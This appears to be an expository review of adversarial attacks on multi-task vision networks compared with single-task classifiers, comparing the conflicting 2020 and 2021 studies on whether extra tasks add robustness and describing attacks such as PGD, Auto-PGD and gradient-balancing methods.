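# The security of multi-task models compared with single-task classifiers

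## Single-task classifiers, multi-task models and why the first were studied more

A multi-task model is one neural network that performs several tasks on the same input. A single-task classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. Both make mistakes when someone tampers with their inputs or training data. Researchers have studied such tampering, and how to resist it, mostly in single-task classifiers. Their results need not hold for a network whose tasks share parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because tampering that harms one task may also harm the others.

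### One backbone, several heads

Consider a car with a forward-facing camera. Its software needs to know what each pixel shows, road or pedestrian or sky (semantic segmentation), and how far away that thing is (depth estimation). The manufacturer could train two separate networks. The common multi-task design has one backbone, which turns the image into features, an array of numbers that all tasks use, and one head per task, which turns those features into a segmentation map or a depth map. Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, write B for the backbone and Hᵢ for the head of task i, so that the output for task i on an image x is

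Fᵢ(x) = Hᵢ(B(x)).

Multi-task designs differ in how many parameters their tasks share. The tasks may share the whole backbone, only its first layers before the network branches, or nothing, in which case the "multi-task model" is a bundle of single-task models. Sharing can greatly reduce the total number of parameters. *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared such designs on three indoor-scene tasks. Three independent networks had 63.83 million parameters in total, while the fully shared model had 21.28 million.

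Related tasks can also make one another more accurate, so developers sometimes add an auxiliary task solely to help the main one. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019), a survey of the security of training methods, gives the example of a developer who has too few pictures to train a facial-expression detector and therefore also trains the network to recognise faces, for which public datasets exist.

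Training minimises a loss, a number that grows with the model's error. Each task has its own loss Lᵢ and its own correct answer yᵢ, and the loss for the whole model is a weighted sum:

L(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ(x, yᵢ).

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* that developers set the weights wᵢ by hand or let training adjust them. Some weighting is hard to avoid because the losses come in different units. If the car's engineers measure depth error in centimetres instead of metres, the depth term becomes a hundred times as large and will dominate the segmentation term unless the depth weight shrinks to match.

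Summing the task losses matters for security because every task then changes the backbone during training. The depth loss, for example, changes the depth head and the backbone but not the segmentation head. Corrupted data for one task can therefore affect the features that all the heads use. Once the car is on the road, an attacker who alters an image to fool the depth head also changes the features that the segmentation head receives, because both heads use the same backbone. How much this harms segmentation has to be measured by experiment.

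### Adversarial examples and the attacker's limits

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model errs. Faint changes to a photograph of a stop sign can make a classifier take it for a different sign while a person notices nothing. The attacker looks for the alteration δ that raises the loss most:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

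Here ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the alteration. Most work uses one of two norms. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value in the image, so an l∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so an l2 budget limits the total change, which the attacker may spread across the image or concentrate on a few pixels. An alteration within an l∞ budget can far exceed a typical l2 budget. For example, changing all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image by 8/255 gives an alteration with an l2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5 that researchers commonly allow on such images.

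The attacker's knowledge also matters. In Rezaei and Liu's terms, an attacker with white-box access may know everything, including the model's parameters and training data. An attacker with black-box access knows almost nothing about the model's internals and typically has to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Anything in between is grey-box access. In a multi-task model, access can differ from head to head. As Zhe and colleagues point out, developers often take a publicly available backbone and train only new heads on it. An attacker may then know the backbone completely but know nothing about a particular head.

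White-box access allows the attacker to compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives for each colour value how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The reasoning is short. For a small alteration the loss changes almost linearly, so the best use of an l∞ budget is to push every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of each gradient entry counts; its size drops out. But the loss is not really linear, and projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

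xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The step size is α, and the projection Π pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Ghamizi and colleagues, for instance, ran 25 steps of 2/255 with an l∞ budget of 8/255. Four steps in one direction can reach that limit from the original image, so most of the steps serve to correct the direction.

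An attacker of a multi-task model also has to choose a loss. A single-task attack uses the loss Lᵢ of one task, so FGSM and PGD run unmodified. A multi-task attack targets several or all outputs at once, most simply by using the sum of the task losses. Attack transfer is the harm that an attack designed for one task or model does to another. A model has a cross-task vulnerability if access to one of its tasks, or an attack on that task, harms a different task.

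The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the correct answers for them. This lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. All 96 were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They were, on average, 7.59 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary models on unaltered images. Tests of any defence should include an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Otherwise, a defence may seem to work only because it keeps FGSM and PGD from finding useful gradients, while the model remains vulnerable.

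In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data to make the trained model err. The aim may be to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Rezaei and Liu described an attacker who adds pictures of John in a particular hat to a face-recognition system's training set. The trained model works normally, except that it identifies anyone wearing the hat as John. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

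Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to determine whether a given record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data. Models that overfit are easier targets because they behave differently on records they were trained on, but Rezaei and Liu cite work in which the attack also succeeded against models that did not overfit.

### Why classifiers came first

Researchers who study multi-task models complain about particular difficulties more often than they explain why single-task classifiers have received more attention, so part of the reason has to be inferred.

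The difficulty they describe most fully is measurement. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so researchers can report an attack's success rate, the share of inputs for which it finds an adversarial example within the budget. It is less clear whether an attack has succeeded if it makes the car's depth map 10% or 30% less accurate. Ghamizi and colleagues observe that a success rate for such tasks is hard to define objectively or requires a manually chosen threshold. The tasks also use different measures. Segmentation is scored from 0 to 1 by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover. Pose estimation counts correctly placed keypoints, such as elbows and knees, and checks their orientation. Depth estimation uses mean squared error. Zhang and colleagues add that a higher value is better on some of these measures and worse on others.

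Both groups fell back on relative measures. Ghamizi and colleagues define the vulnerability of task i as the average, over all test images, of

vᵢ = [ fᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) − fᵢ(x, yᵢ) ] / fᵢ(x, yᵢ),

where fᵢ is whatever error the task uses. This makes tasks comparable on paper, but it has a weakness of its own, which is that the result depends heavily on how good the model was to begin with. An error that grows from 0.02 to 0.06 counts as a rise of 200%, and one that grows from 0.30 to 0.60 as a rise of only 100%. Zhang and colleagues' results give an idea of the spread. They used a similar percentage, averaged over five tasks, and applied PGD to five independent networks. An attack on segmentation alone scored 248%, and one on edge detection alone scored 11.5%. Segmentation may really be that much more fragile, or the yardstick may stretch further for it, and the averaged percentage cannot separate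 the two. Neither group claims that the lack of a common measure drove researchers towards classifiers. It is a reasonable guess, though, since a field that wants to compare defences will start where comparison is easy.

Classification also has shared datasets and leaderboards. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created *RobustBench* as a standard test because flawed evaluations often made models look more robust than they were. It runs AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, on every entry and reports robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still labels correctly. In late 2020 the RobustBench page listed four published defences with robust accuracy below 2% on CIFAR-10, while the best model reached 65.87% under an l∞ budget of 8/255.

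By July 2026, according to Bunzel, the leaderboard held 186 robust models on four tracks, all for image classification. The largest track, CIFAR-10 with the same l∞ budget, had 98 models from 2018 to 2024, and the best robust accuracy was 75.28%. Bunzel attributes that score to a model by Amini and colleagues, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks one by Bartoldson and colleagues first, so it is not entirely clear which model leads. A researcher with a new defence for classifiers can find out within a day or so how it compares with these models.

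*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the only explicit causal claim. It argues that large benchmarks encouraged research on the robustness of classifiers but did little to encourage it for segmentation and object detection, where the amount of computation required also held back large studies. It also notes that popular attack software concentrates on classification. To address the gap, it introduced two benchmarks covering 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, with 6,139 evaluations in all. One result shows why methods from classification research can't simply be reused for other tasks. At an l∞ budget of 8/255, a routine setting for classifiers, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, so the test could not rank them.

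All of those models do a single task, however. Research has thus neglected combinations of tasks as well as most tasks other than classification. The studies of combinations still have little overlap in their data and attack settings. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked models of indoor scenes with 25 steps of PGD at 8/255. Zhe and colleagues used photographs of faces and clothing. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) used driving images and an attack with 40 steps and a budget of 16/255, on a system with a separate model for each task. Comparing the numbers from these papers is therefore a poor way to judge which system is safest.

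Multi-task models also present more cases to study. A set of k tasks contains 2ᵏ − k − 1 groups of two or more, which makes 26 groups for five tasks and 2,036 for eleven. Ghamizi and colleagues evaluated 935 multi-task models built from eleven tasks, and they warn that finding the best combination for a given purpose can take a lot of resources. This may have deterred other researchers, though that is again an inference and not a claim they make.

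Many defences work only on classifiers. Chen and colleagues write that methods for detecting adversarial inputs often depend on the structure of a classifier's output or the layout of its network, and therefore do not carry over to more complex vision tasks. For example, a detector that examines how a model spreads its confidence over the possible labels cannot be used on a depth map, which contains only one distance per pixel.

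A last, more speculative reason is that researchers may have assumed multi-task models pose no new problem. Rezaei and Liu remark that ordinary attacks on single-task models also work on multi-task models, which could easily suggest this. But an attack that works equally well on one output of both kinds of model can still have side effects only in the multi-task model.

### How far the neglect still holds

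Researchers have an interest in claiming that their subject is neglected, and such claims go out of date. In 2019 Rezaei and Liu wrote that the vulnerabilities of multi-task learning, and possible defences, "have not been studied yet". Two years later Ghamizi and colleagues called them "barely studied" and credited a 2020 paper by Mao and colleagues with opening the subject. The first version of *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contrasted the thoroughly studied security of single-task models with "scarce" research on multi-task ones.

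In May 2024, however, Zhe and colleagues wrote that researchers had "studied extensively" the adversarial attacks on multi-task classifiers. The two groups disagree more about how to describe the research than about the facts. Zhe and colleagues cite five references, and the work they discuss by name, by Mao, Guo, Sobh and their respective co-authors, also appears in the 2023 paper as evidence that such research is scarce. The later version of that paper still says "scarce", and it dates from May 2024 or later because it mentions GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that month.

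In the most recent judgement, from August 2026, Chen and colleagues described the benefits of multi-task learning for robustness as "quite well-explored". They cite eight works, none later than 2022, and one is by Ghamizi and colleagues, who dispute that those benefits are reliable. For comparison, the RobustBench page of late 2020 already listed a count of more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness as a whole. Although lists of related work leave papers out, multi-task models seem to have been little studied compared with classifiers throughout the period, even after work on their security began to appear in 2020.

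### The questions of 2019 and 2023

Rezaei and Liu did no experiments on multi-task models, but they described what should be tested. Their first example was a developer who has too few pictures of facial expressions and uses a public face-recognition dataset for an auxiliary task. They asked whether an attacker could poison that dataset to plant a backdoor that affects expression recognition, without touching the expression data. They added that it is far from obvious how the attacker should craft the images.

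Their other example was a self-driving car whose network predicts the steering direction and, as an auxiliary task, classifies the type of road. It raises the question of whether an attacker can learn about the steering task by querying the model with different kinds of road and working out how the two outputs are related. It also raises the question of whether he can use task A to craft an adversarial input against task B. He might do this because he has a dataset only for A, or because A is easier to fool. In the car's case, he would change the steering by changing the apparent type of road, without needing to know which pixels affect the steering.

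In 2023, Zhang and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, one with white-box access to the entire model. They asked how secure multi-task models are against conventional single-task attacks, whether anyone can design an attack that hits multiple tasks simultaneously, and whether task sharing and adversarial training increase a model's robustness. In the later version, "secure" became "robust", and the attack has to reach all tasks in the model. The third question is now essentially how parameter sharing affects robustness, without implying that it helps, and adversarial training is covered in the experiments instead.

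The oldest experimental dispute in the field is over whether adding tasks makes a model harder to attack. Mao and colleagues claimed in 2020 that it does.

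## Does training on more tasks make a model harder to attack?

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that networks are easy to fool partly because developers train them on too few tasks. They proved that an attacker who has to fool several tasks at once does less damage on average for the same perturbation budget. They also concluded from their experiments that training on extra tasks protects a model even when the attacker targets only one output. Ghamizi and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 935 models, and found that extra tasks often did not protect the model.

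### How task gradients cancel

Mao and colleagues define a model's vulnerability as the largest change in its loss that an attacker can cause within the budget ε, averaged over images. Since the loss is almost linear over very small alterations, the best l2 attack moves the image along the gradient and changes the loss by ε times the gradient's length. To this approximation, a model with longer gradients is more vulnerable.

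Suppose the attacker targets M tasks and tries to raise the average of their losses. Write rᵢ for the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the image. The attacker follows the averaged gradient

R = (1/M) Σᵢ rᵢ,

which has the squared length

‖R‖² = (1/M²) · ( Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖² + 2 Σ rᵢ·rⱼ ),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different tasks. Everything depends on those products. If the alteration that most harms depth estimation has nothing to do with the one that most harms segmentation, their product is zero on average and the two gradients partly cancel in the sum.

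The proof assumes that each task's gradient averages to zero over the images and that all tasks have the same expected squared length, σ². Mao and colleagues allow each pair of tasks its own covariance. The result is easier to read if every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs then contributes ρσ² on average, so that

E‖R‖² = σ² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M,

and the vulnerability is proportional to the square root:

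√[ (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M ].

The expression equals 1 for one task. For four unrelated tasks (ρ = 0) it is 0.5, so the attacker can increase the average loss only half as much. For four tasks with ρ = 0.5 it is 0.79. If ρ = 1, the four tasks are effectively one task, and adding tasks doesn't help. For related tasks, the expression approaches √ρ as the number of tasks M grows. At ρ = 0.5 it never falls below 0.71, and using four tasks gives about 70% of the possible reduction.

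All of this concerns the average loss, so it doesn't show that any one task is safer. Suppose a model has four tasks, including depth, whose gradients all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. An attacker who follows the averaged gradient raises each task's loss by 0.5ε. If he attacks depth alone, he raises its loss by ε, just as he could if the model had no other tasks. With twice the budget, he can raise all four losses by ε each. If he cares about the sum of the losses, the joint attack does more damage, adding 2ε in total compared with ε for the attack on depth.

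M also refers to the number of tasks under attack, whereas the paper's title is about learning. The proof applies to a model that is already trained and considers attacks on different numbers of tasks. It does not cover how training on depth changes the backbone and therefore the segmentation gradient. Any protection against a single-task attack would have to come from that change, and Mao and colleagues have experiments on this but no proof.

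Some of the assumptions are shaky too. The argument for the zero average is that the model has converged, but convergence brings the average gradient with respect to the parameters to zero, and the attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input. The assumption that the tasks' gradients have equal lengths is a bigger problem. If segmentation has a gradient of length 10 and depth has an unrelated one of length 1, the averaged gradient has a length of about 5. Adding depth to a segmentation model then roughly halves its vulnerability, while adding segmentation to a depth model multiplies its vulnerability by about five.

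### The experiments of 2020

The closest test of the formula used a single task, segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Mao and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate task. They took a network already trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving images, and attacked only randomly chosen sets of output pixels, averaging over 20 random choices. As the number of attacked pixels grew, the gradient became shorter and the network withstood FGSM and PGD better. The improvement was fastest when there were few pixels. The formula predicts this because a few random pixels tend to be far apart and largely unrelated, while a dense set contains many neighbours.

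They then trained models on one to six tasks with equal weights, using Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. They started with segmentation and added depth, edges, keypoints, surface normals (the direction each surface faces) and reshading. The averaged gradient became shorter with each new task except depth, which broke the assumption that the tasks' gradients have equal lengths. They attributed this exception to the unlimited range of depth values, which leads to larger losses and gradients.

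When PGD attacked all tasks together, the multi-task models generally did better than the single-task ones, but by widely varying amounts. On Cityscapes, segmentation under attack barely improved, from 15.75 out of 100 for the single-task model to 16.36 for a model that also estimated depth and reproduced the input image. The depth error fell more clearly, from 6.81 to 5.81. But this comparison favours the multi-task model, because its attacker has to divide the budget among several outputs, while the single-task model's attacker can use all of it on one. The multi-task model could therefore do better even if its backbone is no more robust.

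Single-task attacks avoid that problem because both models face an attacker with the same aim. Mao and colleagues gave the main task a weight of 1 and the auxiliary task a much smaller weight. On Cityscapes, they allowed an l∞ budget of 4/255 and up to 100 attack steps. Under attack, the extra task improved segmentation by 1.2 points and depth by 11%. The segmentation result comes from Houdini, an attack that directly targets the segmentation score. It reduced the single-task model's score from 48.58 to 5.04 and left the better multi-task model at 6.24, and both scores are too low for the models to be useful for driving.

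The largest experiment used eleven Taskonomy tasks. Each was the main task in ten models, paired with a different auxiliary task each time, giving 110 models. The PGD attacks on the main task used 50 steps and a budget of 4/255. Under attack, 90 of the 110 models did better than the single-task model, and the average improvement over all 110, including those that did worse, was 10.23%. On unaltered images, 70 models did better, and the average improvement over all 110 was 4.7%.

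The gains varied widely around the average. The two kinds of depth estimation in the dataset gained 23.6% and 22.6%, while surface normals gained 3.9% and image reconstruction lost 0.9%. Without the two depth tasks, the overall average would be 7.4%. One of those depth results also needs some caution, because the published table lists a smaller error under attack (4.85) than without one (6.37). This looks like a units error, which would not affect the percentages. Results also depended on which other task the network learned. Ordinary depth estimation did 59% better under attack when the network also learned segmentation and 8% worse when it also learned reshading.

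Mao and colleagues set the auxiliary weight in a way that inflates the count of 90. For every pair, they trained one model with a weight of 0.1 and one with 0.01, and kept the one that resisted attack better. They trained each baseline only once. If the auxiliary tasks had no effect, each of the three models would be the most resistant a third of the time, and about 73 of the 110 pairs would still count as improved. Ninety is well above 73, but the 110 pairs share eleven baselines, so a baseline that did poorly by chance can produce up to ten improvements. The result favours extra tasks, though less strongly than 90 independent successes would.

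Mao and colleagues also combined extra tasks with adversarial training. On Cityscapes, again at 4/255, the combination beat ordinary adversarial training by 2.4 points for segmentation and 8.4% for depth, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. Most of the protection came from adversarial training, which raised the single-task model's segmentation score under the Houdini attack from 5.04 to 17.05. Adding the extra task raised it to 19.45, but some of that last gain may have come from a difference in training. For each batch of images, the multi-task version trained on two sets of adversarial examples, one aimed at the main task and one at both tasks, while the single-task version trained on one set. A later method, *GAT* (2023), builds on this idea by adding auxiliary tasks to adversarial training.

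### The replication

In the 2021 preprint of their paper, Ghamizi and colleagues describe their work as a replication of the 2020 study under a broader set of conditions. They used the same eleven Taskonomy tasks but left out Cityscapes, arguing that datasets built around segmentation vary less and that models trained on them are weak even against single-task attacks. They weighted all tasks equally and used PGD with an l∞ budget of 8/255 as their standard attack.

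Ghamizi and colleagues confirmed the earlier conclusions for l2 attacks, but for l∞ attacks they found no reliable benefit, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. They tried l∞ budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and the protection became unreliable above 4/255. They also trained models on pairs of tasks drawn from a set of five, using several kinds of backbone, and no kind made multi-task models reliably safer. With ResNet50 and ResNet152, which are larger versions of the ResNet18 used in the main experiments, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

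The difference between the l2 and l∞ results may come from the strength of the attacks. Ghamizi and colleagues state one budget, 8/255, for both norms. If they used the same number, the l2 attacker could do very little. On a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, an l∞ alteration of 8/255 can have an l2 size of about 13.9, more than 400 times the l2 budget. The linear approximation in the proof is also most accurate for attacks as small as the l2 one. The norm itself is a less convincing explanation. Under an l∞ budget, the damage depends on the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and those entries cancel between tasks in much the same way. The 2020 study also used only l∞ attacks.

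The published figures also favor multi-task learning more than the accompanying text does. Ghamizi and colleagues write that, for every task, the single-task model was no more vulnerable than the multi-task models. Their results cover 20 pairs made from segmentation, two kinds of depth, surface normals and edges. They measure vulnerability as the relative rise in error, so a value of 5 means the error grew by 500%. When PGD attacked the main task alone, 11 of the 20 pairs were less vulnerable than the single-task model. All four pairs with segmentation as the main task were more vulnerable, with values from 0.86 to 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the single-task model. All four with edges as the main task were less vulnerable, with values from 12.93 to 19.29, compared with 22.57, and so were all four with surface normals. When PGD attacked both tasks, 16 of the 20 pairs were less vulnerable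 than the single-task model.

In the table, whether extra tasks help or hurt depends on the task. This fits the paper's conclusion that extra tasks don't reliably help, but not the stronger statement in its text.

### Adding a vulnerable task

Ghamizi and colleagues offer an explanation based on the vulnerability of the individual tasks. They define the marginal vulnerability of a task as the change in the model's vulnerability when the attacker adds that task to the N tasks he already targets. With equal weights, and for small alterations, they show that

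marginal vulnerability ≤ ε · ( E‖r_new‖ + max E‖rᵢ‖ ),

where r_new is the gradient of the added task and the maximum runs over the tasks already under attack. The number of tasks does not appear on the right-hand side. They conclude that what matters is how vulnerable the new task is and how vulnerable the weakest of the old ones is.

However, an upper bound only limits how much a new task can increase the model's vulnerability. It cannot prove harm, because it still holds if the task makes the model safer. This bound is also very loose. If all gradients have length 1, it allows vulnerability to increase by 2ε, even though the vulnerability of an average of such losses can never exceed ε.

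A tighter limit follows from the triangle inequality. The new averaged gradient consists of N parts of the old average, R, and one part of the new gradient, divided by N + 1. Hence

marginal vulnerability ≤ ε · ( E‖r_new‖ − E‖R‖ ) / (N + 1).

Adding a task can make a model more vulnerable only if the new task's gradient is longer, on average, than the averaged gradient of the existing tasks. This supports half of what Ghamizi and colleagues concluded, that adding a fragile task can do harm. But the possible harm shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so the number of tasks also matters, contrary to the other half of their conclusion.

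They also tested the idea by training a model on five tasks and letting the attacker target more and more of them. Vulnerability often rose as targets were added. In two of the four sequences in the main paper, it jumped mainly when segmentation was added, and they named segmentation as the main cause overall. Part of that jump could come from a difference in units, because they measured the increase in raw loss and only segmentation used cross-entropy (the usual loss for assigning labels). The other four tasks used the average absolute error. They also describe the joint loss as a sum. If they plotted that sum, some increase was inevitable, because attacking several unrelated tasks together raises it more than attacking one of them.

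### Weighting the tasks, and attacks that undo it

If a few fragile tasks make a multi-task model easier to attack, giving them less weight in training might help. Ghamizi and colleagues compared models trained with equal weights to models using weights that the creators of Taskonomy had tuned for accuracy. Against PGD, the tuned weights reduced vulnerability on the main task in all 20 pairs, and the effect was large. With depth as the main task and segmentation as the auxiliary task, vulnerability dropped from 5.74 to 1.25.

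They suspected that the new weights had merely made PGD's gradients less useful, and tried two attacks that adjust themselves as they run. Auto-PGD changes its step size and momentum according to its progress. They designed the other one, the weighted gradient attack (WGD), for models with several tasks. An ordinary joint attack adds up the task gradients, so a task with a large loss can decide the direction alone. WGD gives each task's gradient a weight and recalculates it at every step. For task i at step t it computes

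L̃ᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(t) / Lᵢ(0),

which is the current loss divided by the loss at the start, and then divides this ratio by its average over the tasks. The aim is for the attack to reach tasks that contribute little to the joint loss. They adapted the ratio from GradNorm, a method for balancing tasks in training, and the explanation seems not to have survived the move entirely. They take a small ratio to mean that a task is quick to disturb. That makes sense for training, where losses fall, but in an attack the losses rise and the most disturbed task has the largest ratio.

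The table shows the relative rise in error on the main task for five of the pairs, first with equal weights and then with tuned ones.

| Main task (auxiliary task) | PGD | Auto-PGD | WGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (depth) | 0.86 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Depth (segmentation) | 5.74 → 1.25 | 17.17 → 18.27 | 12.86 → 12.66 |
| Euclidean depth (segmentation) | 5.93 → 2.16 | 15.50 → 20.72 | 14.05 → 15.65 |
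| Surface normals (segmentation) | 7.43 → 6.61 | 12.99 → 12.35 | 13.05 → 17.00 |
| Edges (segmentation) | 12.93 → 6.44 | 135.4 → 125.8 | 45.35 → 106.9 |

The advantage disappears under the adaptive attacks, so a developer who tested only with PGD would have wrongly concluded that tuned weights protect the model. Tuned weights reduced vulnerability in 11 of the 20 pairs under Auto-PGD and in 6 under WGD. Individual results vary widely. With depth as the auxiliary task, tuned weights cut the edge detector's value under Auto-PGD from 171.8 to 78.65, but with Euclidean depth they raised it from 159.7 to 377.8.

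For some tasks, switching to Auto-PGD also changes whether adding an auxiliary task helps. Every auxiliary task seemed to protect the edge detector under PGD but made it worse under Auto-PGD, where the single-task model scored 81.77 and the equal-weight pairs scored between 135.4 and 171.8. Auxiliary tasks still helped with surface normals, where the single-task model scored 19.02 and the pairs scored between 12.99 and 17.76. Under Auto-PGD, 9 of the 20 equal-weight pairs beat the single-task model.

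Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the only way left to make these models more robust is to add less vulnerable auxiliary tasks. They write that each single-task model had at least one multi-task counterpart that was safer under the adaptive attacks, but the edge detector under Auto-PGD is an exception. Small differences are weak evidence in any case. The Auto-PGD results list the single-task edge detector twice, once beside each set of task weights, with values of 81.77 and 68.06. A single-task model has no task weights to tune, so that 17% gap presumably comes from chance in the training or the attack.

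### Finding good pairs cheaply

If the choice of tasks matters, a developer needs a way to choose them without training and attacking every combination. Ghamizi and colleagues tested how well three shortcuts predicted actual vulnerability. Stopping training after 50 of 150 epochs (passes through the training data) gave a correlation of 0.55. Using the small ResNet18 to predict results for the larger ResNet50 gave 0.94. Accuracy on unaltered images, which requires no attack, gave 0.98.

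These correlations may be less useful than they look. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of 25, which would be the five single-task models and the 20 pairs combined. Vulnerability varies widely between main tasks, from below 1 for segmentation to above 20 for edges, so any shortcut that separates segmentation models from edge detectors will correlate well with it. But a developer already knows the main task and wants to know which auxiliary task to add. To help with that choice, the correlation would have to be computed separately for each main task rather than pooled across them.

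### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups ran single-task attacks on Taskonomy models with a ResNet18 backbone, so their results can be compared pair by pair.

| | Mao and colleagues | Ghamizi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the auxiliary task | 0.1 or 0.01, against 1 for the main task | equal to the main task |
| l∞ budget | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| PGD | 50 steps of 1/255 | 25 steps of 2/255 |
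| Measure | performance under attack | rise in error relative to the error without attack |

The 20 task pairs that Ghamizi and colleagues published are also among the 110 in the earlier study by Mao and colleagues. Mao's group found an improvement in 16 of them and Ghamizi's group in 11. The two studies found the same direction of effect for only 11 of the 20, about what one would expect if their results were unrelated. This suggests that developers can't rely on either set of results to choose which tasks to combine in a slightly different setting.

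Some of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure vulnerability. In the 2020 results, a network trained only for segmentation scored 43.19 without an attack and 13.36 under attack. One that also learned to detect edges scored 46.18 and 13.95. Mao and colleagues compare the scores under attack and count this as a 4.4% improvement. But the attack increased the error (100 minus the score) by 53% for the single-task network and 60% for the two-task network, because the two-task network was more accurate to begin with. All ten auxiliary tasks improved segmentation's score under attack, but nine of them made it more vulnerable by the relative increase in error, calculated from the same published averages. This could explain much of why one group found that segmentation always benefits and the other that it always suffers. For someone who relies on the output, the error under attack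 seems more useful than the relative increase.

Converting the 2020 results for the 20 shared pairs to the relative measure raises the number that agree only from 11 to 13, so the measure explains only part of the disagreement. The attack budget is another likely factor, since Ghamizi and colleagues found the protection unreliable above 4/255, the budget of the earlier single-task tests.

The task weights are probably another reason the results differ. At a weight of 0.01 the auxiliary task influences the backbone only slightly, while at equal weight it can dominate training if its loss is larger. In the replication, tuned weights lowered vulnerability to PGD, which fits the better results of 2020. But that benefit disappeared under Auto-PGD, which Mao and colleagues, who also chose their weights with care, did not use. They ran up to 100 attack steps and noted that more than 50 made no difference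 on Taskonomy, but an attack with a fixed step size can stop making progress long before it finds the worst alteration. Running Auto-PGD at 4/255 on models with small auxiliary weights would show whether the 2020 gains were real, but nobody appears to have published that test.

### How later work cites the dispute

Later authors have tended to cite whichever side suits their argument. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack on multi-task models appeared in the journal *Neurocomputing* in December 2025, write that the replication "overturned" the 2020 conclusion. That goes further than the replication, in which Ghamizi and colleagues say they do not entirely reject the benefits of auxiliary tasks and only tone down the generality of the claim. Zhang and colleagues also report that models are more vulnerable when their tasks share more parameters, which is a separate question from the number of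 tasks.

Researchers who propose defences, by contrast, tend to think that training on more tasks helps. *Multi-Task Learning with Self-Defined Tasks for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Networks* starts from the premise that earlier work has shown multi-task learning can improve robustness, and creates auxiliary tasks from the labels a dataset already has. Chen and colleagues called the positive effects well explored, but in the same paper they repeat the warning that adding a vulnerable task may weaken the whole model, and they suggest that giving each task its own backbone may be safer than sharing one.

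Extra tasks made some main tasks more robust to some attacks, and surface normals kept the benefit even under Auto-PGD. Neither study supports adding tasks as a general defence. The evidence also doesn't justify calling the idea that extra tasks make a model harder to attack "overturned" or "well explored".

The claim that several tasks are hard to fool together has a further weakness, because both groups tested it mostly by adding up the task losses and running PGD on the total. In the replication's model for depth and segmentation, the value for depth was 5.74 when depth was attacked alone but only 1.99 in the joint attack. The value for segmentation barely changed, from 0.86 when attacked alone to 0.85 in the joint attack. The joint attack was in effect an attack on segmentation, so depth may have been less affected because the attack barely targeted it.

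## Attacking every task with one altered input

A car's camera sends the same image to every head, so an attacker who wants all the outputs to be wrong has to find one alteration that harms them all. The joint attack that mostly hit segmentation suggests that adding up the task losses and running PGD may not produce one. Zhang and colleagues proposed the Dynamic Gradient Balancing Attack (DGBA) in a paper first posted in May 2023 and last revised on 8 December 2025. In most of their tests, DGBA did more damage than the summed loss. They also claim that sharing parameters weakens a model, but their results support this much better for attacks on a single task than for attacks on all tasks.

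### Why the ordinary attacks fall short

The simplest approach is to attack one task and hope that this also harms the others. It is the best way to harm the target task because, as Mao and colleagues point out, the attacker can design the alteration for that task alone. The other tasks are harmed only if the attack transfers to them, and transfer is often weak. In a driving system with a separate model for each of two tasks, Chen and colleagues found that attacking one left the other relatively unaffected, while a joint attack harmed both. Some attackers would want to spare the other tasks, and *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes attacks designed to do so.

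Zhe and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which is to maximise the sum of the task losses. But if one task has much larger gradients than the rest, the direction of the attack depends almost entirely on that task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on indoor scenes, that task was segmentation, and the summed attack produced much the same pattern of damage across tasks as an attack on segmentation only.

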